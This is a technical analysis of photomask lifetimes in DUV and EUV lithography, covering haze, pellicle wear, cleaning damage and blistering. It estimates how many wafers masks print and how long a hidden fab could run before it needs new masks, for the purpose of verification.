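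Electric fields also slowly damage masks. The light itself can create fields around fine features that move chromium across the mask, and *Aging study in advanced photomasks* (2010) links this migration to a gradual change in line widths and a shorter mask life. *193-nm radiation durability study of MoSi binary mask and resulting lithographic performance* (Servin, Belledent and colleagues, 2011) built on earlier work showing that opaque molybdenum silicide is less sensitive to radiation than chrome.

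Few accident rates are public, but even a low rate matters for a whole set. If a fab loses 1% of its masks to accidents each year, it has a 57% chance of losing at least one from an 85-mask set. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 8%. With two copies of every mask and a 1% rate, the chance of losing both copies of at least one mask is below 1%, assuming the losses are independent. Accidents therefore explain why a fab keeps a duplicate set, but they hardly change the average number of wafers a mask prints.

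### Darkening of the pellicle

The pellicle wears out faster than the plate beneath it, but it can be replaced. DUV pellicles are thin fluoropolymer films, which Emily Gallagher of the research center Imec calls ubiquitous and inexpensive in Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV pellicles finally ready*. Sakurai and colleagues found that 193 nm light etches the film's surface, making the film thinner and rougher without changing its chemistry. The film's transmission rises and falls with wavelength, and a new film passes over 99.5% of the light because its transmission peaks at the wavelength used. Thinning shifts that peak, so less light passes through and the image on the wafer darkens.

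The estimated life of 70 kJ/cm² equals 480,000 wafers at the dose assumed in the estimate, or 140,000 at IBM's higher dose per wafer. Losing light has little effect at first. Miyazaki, Uematsu and Ogawa (1999) estimated in *Impact of pellicle damage on patterning characteristics in ArF lithography* that a 1% change in transmission shifts line width by 0.6 nm, and that the newest pellicles of the time would last more than a year.

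Production turned out harsher than this. Solid State Technology's *Haze and sun for mask symposium* describes the annual survey of mask makers that Gregory Hughes of the industry consortium SEMATECH presented in 2008. In the survey, pellicle damage from exposure was the leading reason for returning 193 nm masks. Returning a mask for a new pellicle was routine, but Franklin Kalk of DuPont warned that removing the old adhesive leaves sulfate ions on the surface, where they help haze form.

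*Characterization and reduction of pellicle degradation due to haze formation* (Penley and Bekka, 2017) describes a flash memory fab where haze suddenly increased as the fab moved to newer generations, and the pellicles degraded at the same time. Widening the clearance between the pattern and the edge of the pellicle allowed a much larger dose between cleans. The pellicle can also give off vapors that cause a different, organic haze. According to Kishkovich and colleagues, this haze often appears within 10 wafers as 10,000 or more tiny particles and then disappears permanently after about 10,000 wafers.

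A cheap pellicle keeps particles off a DUV mask, so haze is the usual reason to clean it. Particles land directly on an EUV mask that has no pellicle. Chen's *Mask Contamination* collects industry figures for how often this happens, which range from one particle a day to one every 20,000 wafers.

### The service cycle and what each clean removes

Before cleaning a mask, the fab has to notice that it needs cleaning. KLA-Tencor's *Reticle Manufacturing* describes machines that look for haze on masks in production, because haze appears unpredictably and threatens every wafer that follows. A fab can also inspect printed wafers for a flaw that repeats in every exposure. The mask then goes through a cycle that Photronics sells as a service:

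1. Technicians remove the old pellicle.
2. They clean the surface of the mask.
3. They inspect it again to check that it is clean and the pattern is undamaged.
4. They repair most kinds of damage.
5. They mount a new pellicle.
6. For phase-shift masks, they recertify the phase and the transmission, meaning how far the film delays the light and how much of it the film lets through.

Cleaning has to remove haze without eroding the mask's phase-shift film, but these aims conflict. Traditional cleaning uses hot sulfuric acid with hydrogen peroxide, followed by ammonium hydroxide with hydrogen peroxide. The acid leaves sulfate and the ammonium hydroxide leaves ammonium, the two ingredients of haze. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2002) warned in *Preserving EAPSM Phase and Transmission in the Clean Process* that ammonium hydroxide combined with high-frequency sound waves erodes the film until its phase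 and transmission fall outside the customer's limits.

Engineers at Akrion, which makes cleaning equipment, found the same conflict in the final rinse. *Today's binary and EAPSMs need advanced mask cleaning methods* (Solid State Technology, 2004) reports that a hot water rinse left the least residue but caused the greatest loss of phase. The engineers recommended hot water after the acid step and made it optional in the final rinse. They also replaced the acid and peroxide with ozone mixtures, which changed the film less.

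Most published results compare one cleaning recipe with another, so the absolute film loss per clean has to be estimated. Yamazaki and colleagues give a depth of 75 nm for a phase shift of 180 degrees, so each nanometer of their film accounts for about 2.4 degrees. A common tolerance is about 3 degrees, which allows a loss of about 1.25 nm of film over the mask's life. Assuming each clean shifts the phase by 0.1 to 0.5 degrees, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.04 to 0.2 nm of film, the mask can be cleaned 6 to 30 times. Ten cleans is a reasonable working figure, but a careless recipe could use up the tolerance in two or three.

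Thinning also lets more light through. For a film that passes 6%, losing 1 nm raises transmission by roughly 0.2 percentage points, if the film blocks light only by absorbing it. The mask's life ends when any one property reaches its limit.

Several developments raise the cap. *Photomask cleaning using vacuum ultraviolet (VUV) light cleaning* (Chang, Tang and colleagues, 2007) reports that treating the mask with ozone before the wet clean, which forms a thin protective oxide on the film, reduced the phase loss by more than 79%. A mask limited by phase could therefore go through nearly five times as many cleans. Levenson, editor of the trade journal *Microlithography World*, reported on a completely dry cleaning tool whose maker claimed no effect on the film. Each clean took eight hours and cost about $1,500, and the tool cost around $4 million. The optical density of Hoya's tantalum film,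 a measure of how well it blocks light, started at about 3 and fell by less than 0.02 over repeated test cleans.

A fab can also relax the tolerance. Fixed limits on phase and transmission come from an industry roadmap, and a mask can exceed them and still print well. Engineers have measured phase-shift masks, simulated how much variation in exposure the masks could tolerate after repeated cleaning, and used the results to estimate the maximum number of cleans for each mask. The estimate was higher than the number the fixed limits allow. A verifier should not assume that a state with few spare masks would retire them on the same schedule as a commercial fab with customers to satisfy.

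### A range for wafer life

The wafer life of a mask is the lowest of the limits set by cleaning, light and accidents. The cleaning limit is simple:

limit from cleaning = wafers between cleans × (cleans allowed + 1)

The table applies it to three sets of conditions, with ten cleans allowed in each. The first row uses 3,000 wafers between cleans, the level that Kishkovich and colleagues' hundredfold improvement implies for masks before dry storage. The second row uses Inotera's original target of 20,000, and the last uses the 50,000 claimed for logic fabs.

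| Conditions | Wafers between cleans | Limit from cleaning | Limit from light | Wafer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humid storage and machines, attenuated film | 3,000 | 33,000 | 6,000 to 19,000 | 6,000 to 19,000 |
| Dry storage, 20% humidity in the machines, opaque film | 20,000 | 220,000 | 33,000 to 110,000 | 33,000 to 110,000 |
| Dry storage and dry machines, any film | 50,000 | 550,000 | Over 200,000 | Over 200,000 |

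Light limits the mask's life in every row, though the limit in the last row is only the highest dose that IBM tested. Humidity inside the lithography machine is therefore the largest unknown. Yamazaki and colleagues thought in 2012 that converting every machine to dry air would cost too much, but a fab that used a few machines for one design would have fewer to convert.

The first row is unlikely for a fab that can make 7 nm-class chips. By 2010, Kishkovich and colleagues called dry storage an industry standard, and a fab that did not use it would have to replace its demanding masks every few weeks. A sensible lower estimate is therefore about 30,000 wafers. The upper estimate comes from the memory fabs that reportedly printed 200,000 to 300,000 wafers without haze. If that claim is right, their masks lasted at least that long.

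The best evidence for the middle of the range is a remark about ordinary practice in the IBM patent. Bartlau and colleagues say that a high-volume manufacturer may use a mask for 100,000 wafers or more, and they expected that doses on 32 nm masks could exceed hundreds of kJ/cm². They were engineers at a chipmaker and had no storage equipment to sell. But their process was several generations behind 7 nm, and tighter tolerances could lower the figure.

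The range applies to the demanding masks, about 34 of an 85-mask DUV set. Many of the others work at 248 nm or longer wavelengths, where the film does not oxidize and haze is much rarer. If only the demanding masks wear out and the fab keeps two copies of each of the others, printing 240,000 wafers in a year takes about 370 masks at a life of 30,000 wafers, about 200 at 100,000 and 170 at 300,000. If every mask wore out equally, as in the earlier calculation, a life of 30,000 wafers would require 680 masks.

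### What the upkeep requires

Maintaining masks takes equipment and supplies even when a fab buys no new ones. The fab can maintain its masks itself or send them to a mask shop.

| Task | Equipment | Supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Storing masks | Purged cabinets, pods, an air purification system | Very dry, filtered air; replacement purifiers and filters |
| Finding defects | Mask inspection machine or wafer inspection machine | Service and spare parts |
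| Cleaning | Wet cleaning tool, ozone generator, ultraviolet lamp, sometimes a dry cleaning tool | Sulfuric acid, hydrogen peroxide, ammonium hydroxide, ultrapure water, alcohol for drying |
| Checking and repair | Electron microscope for line widths, phase and transmission meter, electron-beam repair tool | Repair gases, service |
| Changing pellicles | Removal and mounting tools | New pellicles, adhesive |

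Cleaning chemicals are the least distinctive items, since fabs use the same ones on wafers in far larger amounts. Pellicles are more specific to masks, and a fab uses them at a steady rate. A fab that prints 240,000 wafers a year with an 85-mask set and cleans each mask every 50,000 wafers would do about 400 cleans a year and mount a new pellicle after each one. If it cleaned each mask every 20,000 wafers, it would need about 1,000 pellicles a year. A fab with a frozen design would still have to keep buying pellicles, and a verifier could look for those purchases.

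## Estimating the life of an EUV mask

An EUV mask probably lasts 40,000 to 200,000 wafers, and a reasonable single estimate is 100,000. A DUV mask in the same well-run fab probably lasts two to five times as long. Most of the difference comes from cleaning, because EUV masks are often used without a pellicle and each clean changes the mask a little.

The life of an EUV mask matters only for states that have EUV machines, and only 11 to 15 of the roughly 81 masks in a 5 nm set are EUV masks. But these print the finest layers, so the fab can't make the chip once they wear out.

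### The mirror, the cap and the absorber

The mirror of an EUV mask is a stack of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers, and each boundary between them reflects a little of the light. Each pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, half the wavelength, so the small reflections reinforce one another. The whole stack is 250 to 350 nm thick, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*.

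Silicon oxidizes easily, so mask makers cover the stack with a cap of ruthenium. *Ruthenium Capping Layer Preservation for 100X Clean Through pH Driven Effects* (Dattilo, Dietze and Hsu, 2016) gives the cap's thickness as 2 to 3 nm, or about ten atoms. Ruthenium lets most EUV light through and resists corrosion fairly well. The patterned absorber sits on top of the cap, and where the mask shop has etched the absorber away, only the cap separates the mirror from the cleaning bath.

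Most absorbers have been based on tantalum. Chipmakers have started to move to "low-n" absorbers, which reflect some light out of phase with the rest, much as an attenuated film does on a DUV mask. Micron's Ezequiel Russell says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that low-n absorbers improve contrast and make the printed lines more even. Older tests of mask life are less useful for these absorbers, since a cleaning recipe that is safe for tantalum may damage the material that replaces it.

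### Carbon, tin and particles

Before EUV production began, Gallagher, Wood and colleagues (2010) noted in *A lifetime study of EUV masks* that without a pellicle to shield the mask inside the machine, a fab would have to clean off whatever collected on it.

Carbon collects when EUV light breaks up stray hydrocarbon molecules on the surface. A 10 nm carbon film absorbs about 5% of the light, according to the slides *EUV optics lifetime* (2016). On a mask, such a film absorbs about 10% in total, because light crosses it once on the way in and again on the way out. A tin film only 1 nm thick absorbs about 10% in one pass and nearly 20% in two. The tin comes from the light source, which makes EUV light by vaporizing tin droplets, and it contaminates masks continuously, according to a conference abstract quoted in *A couple of interesting EUV defect reports from SPIE this week*.

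A thin, even film of carbon mostly reduces the fab's output, because the machine can make up for the lost light with a longer exposure. Carbon on the sides of the absorber lines is more troublesome because it changes their width. Fabs can remove the carbon, but *A novel cleaning approach to remove the carbon contaminant from Ru surface* notes that the usual treatments, acid with peroxide or ultraviolet light with ozone, can oxidize the mask's surface and etch the absorber.

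Particles usually determine when a mask needs cleaning. Among the rates that Chen collects, SK hynix's figure from 2015 is up to one particle a day. ASML, which makes the machines, had a target of one per 10,000 wafers in 2019, and Micron assumed one per 20,000 in 2025. The machines have probably become cleaner, but these numbers are weak evidence for that, because the first is a worst case, the second a goal and the third an assumption. *EUV mask defectivity* (Jonckheere, 2017) also discusses particles on the back of the mask. The machine clamps the mask by its back, so a particle there can bend it and distort the image.

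### Cleaning and the ruthenium cap

Cleaning can damage the cap in two ways. Strong oxidizing agents can turn ruthenium into an oxide that boils at 40 °C and evaporates, leaving the metal thinner. Oxygen can also pass through the cap and oxidize the top silicon layer. Silicon dioxide takes up more room than silicon, so it pushes the ruthenium up until it peels. The absorber blocks the oxygen, so the peeling happens in the clear areas, where the mask needs to reflect light.

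Dattilo and his co-authors, of the cleaning-equipment maker SUSS MicroTec, tested how much of this depends on the cleaning liquid. They repeated only the final step of a cleaning cycle on test masks under ultraviolet light, because most ruthenium damage occurs in that step.

| Liquid | Acidity (pH) | Condition of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical A | 4 to 6 | Massive peeling near the top and bottom of the mask after 100 cleans; none in the center |
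| Chemical B | 6 to 8 | No damage after 30 cleans; peeling after 60 |
| Chemical C | 10 to 12 | No peeling after 100 cleans; one spot became rougher |

They attribute the third liquid's success partly to its alkalinity and partly to its bulky molecules, which they expected to make it harder for oxygen to reach the silicon. The center of the first mask was undamaged, which suggests that the etching that created the pattern also affects damage. Damage also varied with the company that made the mask. A verifier who knows only the cleaning recipe therefore can't predict when a given mask will peel.

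The experiment shows that a cap can survive 100 final cleans, but it is weak evidence for how long a whole mask lasts. The engineers examined the ruthenium with electron microscopes and a scanning probe, and did not report printing wafers from the masks after the cleans. A complete cleaning cycle also includes steps besides the final clean.

Some results on reflectivity are also encouraging. SUSS claims in *Extending the Ruthenium Capping Layer Life Time of Extreme Ultra-Violet Lithography Photomasks* that a different cleaning process reduced reflectivity by an average of 0.04% per clean over 70 cleans. That would be 0.4% over ten cleans and about 3% over all 70, which a fab could correct with a slightly longer exposure.

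Mask makers can also strengthen the cap. *Ruthenium (Ru) peeling and predicting robustness of the capping layer* (Jang, John and colleagues, 2014) reports that a cap with a buffer layer of boron carbide was at least three times stronger than ordinary ruthenium. But in 2025, according to Chen, TSMC engineers evaluating new cap materials still found that oxygen from the cleaning process got through ruthenium and made it peel in the areas without absorber. TSMC runs more EUV production than any other company, so its continued search for a better cap is decent evidence that the old one limits mask life.

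### Cleaning and the absorber lines

Cleaning can also narrow or reshape the absorber lines, and this seems to happen sooner than peeling. Published results on how soon appear to differ, mostly because the tests measured different things.

*22X mask cleaning effects on EUV lithography process and lifetime*, by George, Chen and colleagues, compares a mask cleaned 22 times with an identical uncleaned one. Each clean used sulfuric acid with peroxide, then a mixture of ammonia and peroxide with high-frequency sound. Every two to four cleans, the team printed lines 40 nm and 36 nm wide from both masks on the same day, using a small research machine in Berkeley. They compared the roughness of the lines, as well as the depth of focus and exposure latitude, which are how far the focus and the dose can vary before the lines print wrong. The cleaned mask did as well as the uncleaned one throughout.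 A plain sample with the same layers reflected as much light after 23 cleans as before. A similar experiment on the same machine also showed little change after 33 cleans.

These results are weak evidence about how long today's masks will last, because the measurements were too coarse. The uncertainty in printed line width was about 2 nm. On the mask itself, the lines that print at 36 nm shrank from 174.2 to 168.0 nm after 22 cleans, which George and colleagues treated as within their microscope's 5% error. Bartlau and colleagues allowed only 3 nm of drift over the life of an advanced DUV mask, and the test could not have reliably detected a change twice that size. The test also printed lines more than twice as wide as those in a 5 nm process.

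*Effect of SPM-based cleaning POR on EUV mask performance* reports that Samsung engineers put masks through 30 acid cleans and 20 rounds of exposure in an early EUV machine. Line width was the only property that changed significantly, and the engineers developed an acid-free process in response. *Film loss-free cleaning chemicals for EUV mask lifetime elongation* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2015) describes severe loss of tantalum absorber in the acid mixture, which also removed carbon poorly. Chen reports from the same work that line widths could change after as few as ten cleans. The Samsung engineers screened several hundred combinations of chemicals, chose a few that removed almost no film, and tested them through 50 cleans.

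One harsh recipe therefore began to affect one kind of absorber at ten cleans. Dattilo and colleagues reproduce another early result that fits this, a 2011 measurement of printed line widths over ten cleans in which most of the change came between the fourth clean and the tenth.

Micron's 2025 study is the most relevant because it used low-n absorbers and looked at how well the mask still printed. According to Chen, the width and sidewall shape of the absorber lines changed after a single clean. After ten cleans, some vulnerable two-dimensional features, such as corners and line ends, had lost significant depth of focus and exposure latitude. These features are harder to print than long parallel lines. George and colleagues printed only parallel lines, so their test would have missed this damage even with better instruments.

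A simple calculation connects the number of cleans to the tolerance:

cleans allowed = permitted change in line width ÷ change per clean

If each clean removes 0.1 nm from the lines on the mask, a mask with a 3 nm tolerance can go through 30 cleans. At 0.3 nm per clean, it can go through ten. Halving the tolerance to 1.5 nm reduces these numbers to 15 and five. Gentler chemicals therefore allow more cleans, while tighter tolerances allow fewer. Ten is a sensible working figure for an advanced logic chip, as it was for DUV phase-shift masks, but it could be several times too low for a fab that has developed a gentle enough cleaning process. Chipmakers keep these recipes secret. TSMC has publicized its EUV mask cleaning process, but Semiconductor Engineering found the company vague about how it works.

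### Blisters

Besides cleaning, damage from hydrogen can end a mask's life. EUV machines contain low-pressure hydrogen, which helps keep the mirrors and masks clean, and the light turns some of it into a plasma. The plasma can make layers of the mask separate and bulge, which engineers call blistering. A bulge distorts the mask's mirror, and washing cannot flatten it.

Blistering depends on exposure, so it would limit how many wafers a mask could print even if the mask never needed cleaning. TNO, a Dutch research organization, has cited a report of bulges after about 40,000 wafers. If that were typical, no EUV mask would last until its tenth clean at Micron's particle rate. But this is a single second-hand figure, and blistering also depends on the mask's materials and the gas in the machine, so the figure is more useful as a warning than as an average. Laboratories have built machines that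 speed up exposure to study blisters, but an accelerated test must also reproduce the small amount of water vapor in a real machine, because the vapor changes how the surface oxidizes.

### Whether to use a pellicle

A pellicle on an EUV mask blocks some of the light and soon wears out. The light crosses it twice, so a membrane that transmits 90% on each pass lets through only 81%. Current polysilicon membranes also reflect stray deep-ultraviolet light from the source, and Russell says the filter needed to block it removes 20% of the remaining EUV light. Together, the two losses cut the light by about 35%, and the machine's output falls with it.

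For that reason Micron does not use pellicles. It cleans its masks more often instead, and keeps duplicates so that the machines can run while a mask is away. Russell admits that this shortens the life of the masks.

Membranes made of carbon nanotubes pass more light and may not need the filter. But in 2025 Russell said that they lasted for fewer than 10,000 wafers, and that when one fails it shatters "into a million pieces inside the scanner", which stops production. He knew of nobody using them in high volume. Other tests from 2025 also gave short lives. Chen cites a metal silicide membrane that passed 92% of the light at first and 90% after four hours under a 400-watt source, and broke after five. A nanotube membrane with a special coating lasted 13 hours, or fewer than 800 wafers at 1,400 wafers a day. This need not contradict Russell, who gave only an upper limit, and a test may strain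 a membrane more than production does.

With membranes this short-lived, a mask with a pellicle may be cleaned more often than a bare one. The fab has to inspect the mask each time it changes the membrane. If it also cleans the mask then, a membrane that lasts 10,000 wafers means cleaning every 10,000 wafers, while a bare mask at Micron's particle rate needs cleaning every 20,000. Chen also reports a warning from Samsung that a pellicle can hinder the hydrogen that removes contamination from the mask, which might make cleaning more frequent still.

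Even so, Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025) reports that 57% of respondents in a survey of people at 51 companies expected a pellicle to make an EUV mask last up to three times as long. To triple the life of a mask that a fab would otherwise clean every 20,000 wafers, the pellicle would have to survive about 60,000 wafers, at least six times what Russell reported. The respondents were probably thinking of pellicles that do not exist yet, or of machines with more particles than Micron assumes.

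Whether to use a pellicle also depends on the chip. Memory makers can repair chips with spare circuits, and Chan-Uk Jeon, who ran mask development at Samsung, says productivity matters most to them. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, thinks a maker of 800 mm² GPUs would probably want a pellicle, because a particle on the mask could ruin every chip.

A maker of accelerators could work without pellicles in clean EUV machines if it inspected constantly, but not in dirtier ones. This fits the warning in *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles* (Chen, 2025) that a few particles can cut yield sharply. Suppose a fab checks a wafer after every 100, as often as Chen thinks it may have to. A particle on the mask then spoils about 50 wafers on average before anybody notices. With one particle per 20,000 wafers, a layer loses 0.25% of its wafers, and twelve EUV layers together lose about 3%. With one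 particle per 1,400 wafers, the early SK hynix rate, the twelve layers lose roughly a third. These estimates assume that every particle ruins a large die, but some land on dark areas and do no harm, and the fab can strip and reprint some wafers if it finds the flaw before etching.

TSMC, which makes most of the world's leading accelerators, is investing in pellicles. Jim Wiley, a mask consultant on the survey's panel, said the company was converting an old fab to make its own membranes. 3DTested's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* lists pellicle technology among the most important advances behind TSMC's rising EUV output. TSMC's membranes may well outlast the ones Russell described, so a verifier should treat his figure of 10,000 wafers as a 2025 figure that could soon be out of date.

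### Chen's estimate of 200,000 wafers

Chen offers the clearest public estimate of an EUV mask's life. He assumes that a fab cleans a mask every 20,000 wafers, or about every two weeks, and discards it after ten cleans, which gives a life of 200,000 wafers. The formula used earlier for DUV masks gives 220,000 because it also counts the wafers printed before the first clean.

The figure of 20,000 wafers comes from Micron's assumed particle rate, so it applies to a bare mask in a clean machine at a memory maker. If particles arrive at random, 20,000 is an average, and about half of all masks would pick up a particle within the first 14,000 wafers. A fab making large dies would have to clean the mask for almost any particle that prints, while a memory maker could leave some alone. For accelerators, ASML's older target of 10,000 is a reasonable, cautious alternative.

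Chen's estimate of ten cleans comes from the Micron and Samsung results, but neither group found that a mask became useless at that point. Micron saw serious losses in some vulnerable shapes, and a fab could keep using the mask if its chip had few of those shapes or if it accepted a lower yield. A fab with strict tolerances might stop sooner. The 2011 measurement, in which most of the change began after the fourth clean, suggests four as a pessimistic estimate.

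| Assumptions | Wafers between cleans | Cleans allowed | Wafer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early machines, one particle a day | 1,400 | 10 | 15,000 |
| ASML's target, strict tolerances | 10,000 | 4 | 50,000 |
| ASML's target | 10,000 | 10 | 110,000 |
| Micron's particle rate | 20,000 | 10 | 220,000 |
| Micron's particle rate, gentle chemicals | 20,000 | 30 | 620,000 |

The first row describes machines from about 2015, which nobody would plan to use for long production. The last row holds only if the absorber, cap and mirror all survive 30 cleans and the mask avoids blisters for more than 600,000 wafers, which no published test comes close to showing. The remaining rows run from 50,000 to 220,000 wafers, and the report of bulges at 40,000 lowers the bottom of the range a little, so 40,000 to 200,000 wafers covers the credible cases. The middle value of 100,000 is lower than Chen's because an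 accelerator has large dies and tight tolerances.

Chen's figure of two weeks is the least certain part of the estimate, but it affects only how many days the mask lasts. It implies about 1,400 wafers a day, or 60 an hour. In *Exposing EUV* (March 2026), Chen used a filing by SK hynix to put real EUV production at effectively less than 100 wafers an hour. At 100 an hour without a pause, a machine would print 20,000 wafers with the mask in a little over eight days. A fab that prints several layers on each machine would take much longer to print that many with one mask.

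### How much longer DUV masks last

Chen also cites a claim that optical masks last five times as long as EUV masks. It comes from a 2023 work on mask economics by G. Scheid, probably the Glen Scheid identified as operations manager at Micron in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*. If so, the ratio may reflect mask life at a memory maker that cleans its EUV masks often because it uses no pellicles.

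The 2025 survey supports Russell's claim that EUV masks without pellicles wear out sooner than DUV masks, but the fivefold ratio is hard to reconcile with the separate estimates of mask life. If an EUV mask lasts 200,000 wafers, a DUV mask would have to last a million. By the conversion used earlier, that is a dose of 150 to 500 kJ/cm², well beyond the 100 kJ/cm² at which the film tests stopped. If a DUV mask lasts 100,000 wafers, an EUV mask would last only 20,000, and a fab with Micron's particle rate would discard masks without ever cleaning them.

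Comparing fabs of similar quality removes most of the conflict. The estimate of 100,000 wafers for DUV masks allows for humid lithography machines, in which 193 nm light widens the lines. An EUV mask is used in a near-vacuum, so it does not have that problem. In a fab with dry machines and dry storage, cleaning would limit a DUV mask to about 550,000 wafers, which is five times the EUV figure of 110,000 and two and a half times the figure of 220,000. It is therefore plausible that DUV masks last two to five times as long as EUV masks in a fab that takes good care of both. Where the DUV machines are humid, the two may last about equally long.

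For a verifier, the EUV masks add a modest number of plates to the total but need steadier replacement. A fab that prints 240,000 wafers a year with 12 EUV masks in its set would need six copies of each, or 72 EUV masks a year, if each mask lasts 40,000 wafers. It would need 36 if they last 100,000 wafers, and 24 if they last 200,000, which is no more than the duplicate set it would hold anyway. Two copies of each of the other 69 masks come to 138.

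Maintaining EUV masks also takes more specialized equipment than maintaining DUV masks. Christopher Progler of Photronics points out that actinic inspection tools, which examine a mask with EUV light, are very expensive and work only on EUV masks. A fab without one could still check its wafers for repeating flaws, but it would have a harder time confirming that a cleaned mask was good before using it again.

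## Judging when a hidden fab could stop changing its masks

A mask that can print 100,000 wafers reduces mask purchases only if the fab keeps using the same pattern for that long. New fabs usually change the pattern sooner, often long before the mask wears out. A fab that develops a 7 nm-class process by itself would probably go through about two years of mask changes before it could freeze a design, while one that copies a working chip and its manufacturing process might need almost no changes.

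### Why a mask fits only one process

The features on a 7 nm-class chip are much smaller than the 193 nm wavelength of the light that prints them, so a mask shop distorts each pattern before writing it. Without this optical proximity correction (OPC), corners would print rounded, lines would print short, and a line's width would depend on how close its neighbors are. The guide *Optical Proximity Correction (OPC)* gives the example of engineers exaggerating a corner on the mask so that it prints sharp. Engineers also add small shapes that do not print but help the lines beside them to print.

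Software calculates the distortions from a model of how each mask shape will print. The model has to cover the optics of the lithography machine, the chemistry of the resist and usually the etching. The patent application *Method for real time monitoring and verifying optical proximity correction model* (2007) says that engineers generally fit the model to wafers that have gone through the same lithography and etch steps as the product.

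Suppose a fab switches to a resist that prints the ends of lines 5 nm shorter. The old masks were corrected for the old resist, so some wires now stop short of the contacts they should touch. A different exposure dose would move the line ends, but it would also change the widths of all the other lines. The fab needs to correct the pattern again and make a new mask for that layer.

Smaller changes do less harm because a fab can shift the dose or focus, or tune the lighting of a new machine to imitate the old one. A fab with one frozen design would make these adjustments to keep using its existing masks, whereas a fab developing new products can make new masks to suit its machines.

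Changing the optics also seems to be easier than changing the resist. In *OPC model separability speeds computational lithography* (Semiconductor Digest, 2008), engineers at the machine maker ASML and its subsidiary Brion fitted a model at one optical setting, with an error of 0.95 nm. They then used it to predict line widths at four other settings, with errors of 0.96 to 1.28 nm, without measuring more wafers for the fit. All the tests used the same resist process. The result is only a rough guide, because the engineers worked for the company that sells the software and their process was much older than 7 nm. Even with a good model, the fab would need new masks if the old corrections no longer worked.

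### What a new fab goes through first

To fit a correction model, a fab prints wafers from a test mask covered with simple shapes and measures the printed shapes. A later article in Semiconductor Digest gives the number of shapes as up to tens of thousands per model. The ASML and Brion engineers said that exposing the wafers took less than an hour and calculating the model took days, but measuring the wafers and cleaning up the data could take weeks or months.

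The fab may have to do this several times. According to *Data Efficient Lithography Modeling with Transfer Learning and Active Data Selection* (2018), engineers moving from a 10 nm to a 7 nm process try different design rules, light sources and resists, and accurate lithography models need a large amount of expensive data. The paper explores reusing data from the older process to reduce the number of new measurements. A state with its own older process might shorten this stage in the same way.

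The number of test masks is probably small, because one plate holds thousands of shapes and layers with the same lighting and resist can share a model. Around 40 seems a reasonable allowance for the roughly 34 demanding layers of a 7 nm set, though no public count of test masks is available.

After that the fab makes its first full set of masks for the product, which usually contains mistakes. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people in chip development, 320 of them on custom chips, with strong participation from processor, GPU and AI accelerator projects. Only 5% of the custom-chip group reported first-silicon success, where the first version is good enough to produce, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, writes that the overwhelming majority of respondents needed several versions.

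In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Foster put the historical rate of first-time silicon success at around 30%, with 24% in the survey before 2024. Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the drop from 14.4% to 5% is a fairer comparison than the longer trend. The latest figure is still uncertain. If all 320 participants answered, 5% is only 16 people, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 3% to 7%. Siemens also sells software for finding design errors, so it may benefit from reporting low success rates. Even so, a verifier can safely assume that a new accelerator will need more than its first mask set.

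The survey doesn't show how many masks each new version replaces. Designers often scatter spare transistors across a chip so they can fix an error by rewiring, which leaves the masks for the transistor layers unchanged. Software can work around other errors. A state making chips for its own use might also accept faults that a company's customers would not.

A chip that works can still need new masks. Fortune reported in August 2024 that Nvidia had changed a mask of its Blackwell GPU to improve yield. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says "Blackwell" GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that customers had received samples in the same quarter. Nvidia told analysts that the fix required no functional changes, according to Fierce Sensors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4*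 (2024) reported that the fix involved only some layers of the chip. If Nvidia, with its experience, had to do this, a new fab with a new process probably will too.

Other yield problems need no new masks. Particles fall on wafers at random and ruin chips whatever the pattern. In its technical journal, Intel (1998) describes inspecting wafers at several points in the process to find which machine is shedding particles. A fab with a frozen design can keep doing this, so its yield may keep rising for years. It needs new masks only for faults that the pattern causes, such as two lines that tend to touch because they print slightly too wide.

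The state can also accept the yield loss from those faults. If it freezes the chip at a yield of 30% when revised masks would have given 60%, it must print twice as many wafers for the same number of chips. That doubles its use of resist, blank wafers and machine time. The state would stop changing masks sooner but become easier to detect by other means.

The delay comes mostly from waiting for masks and wafers. A mask shop needs about 12 days to make an advanced mask, and the wafers must then go through the whole process before anyone can test a chip. Intel's journal gave six weeks as an example of that processing time, when a process had over 150 steps. A 7 nm-class process has many more, so three months is a fair guess. At that rate, two rounds of process tests, a first version of the chip and two corrected versions would take 15 months. Finding the cause of each fault would bring the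 total to about two years.

### Copying a chip and process that already work

The two-year estimate assumes that the hidden fab develops the process and corrects the chip itself. A state could instead do both in a declared fab, where inspectors expect to see mask orders, and then build a second, hidden fab that runs the same process with the same masks.

Intel's experience shows that close copying can work. In the 1980s its yields fell every time it moved a new technology or product into production, which its engineers called the "Intel U". It responded with a policy named Copy Exactly, duplicating the development plant's equipment, suppliers, plumbing, clean room and training. An Intel executive said in a talk published by Stanford's entrepreneurship program, STVP (2024), that Intel's factories even had the same paint and tiles.

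Before the policy, a new Intel factory could take about a year to match the yield of the development line. Intel reported that, under the policy, two new factories matched it from the start. The company could then move products between sites without requalifying anything except the masks. Intel was judging its own method, and the processes dated from the 1990s, but the company still says it transfers new processes identically from a central development fab.

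The method requires the same machines and materials, and great care. Intel's engineers found that air pressure and the temperature of rinse water affected the results, and that the length of a cooling hose had once caused a catastrophic failure. A hidden fab would need the same models of lithography and etching machine as its parent, and resist from the same suppliers. If it had to use substitutes, the corrections on the masks might no longer be right.

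China may offer a current test of this. STEEL Team and colleagues say that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, at the government's direction. *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, says that Huali began research on 7 nm chips in 2025 and planned to reach a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei and domestic equipment suppliers were helping. So even with outside help, going from research to production at that scale seems to take one to two years.

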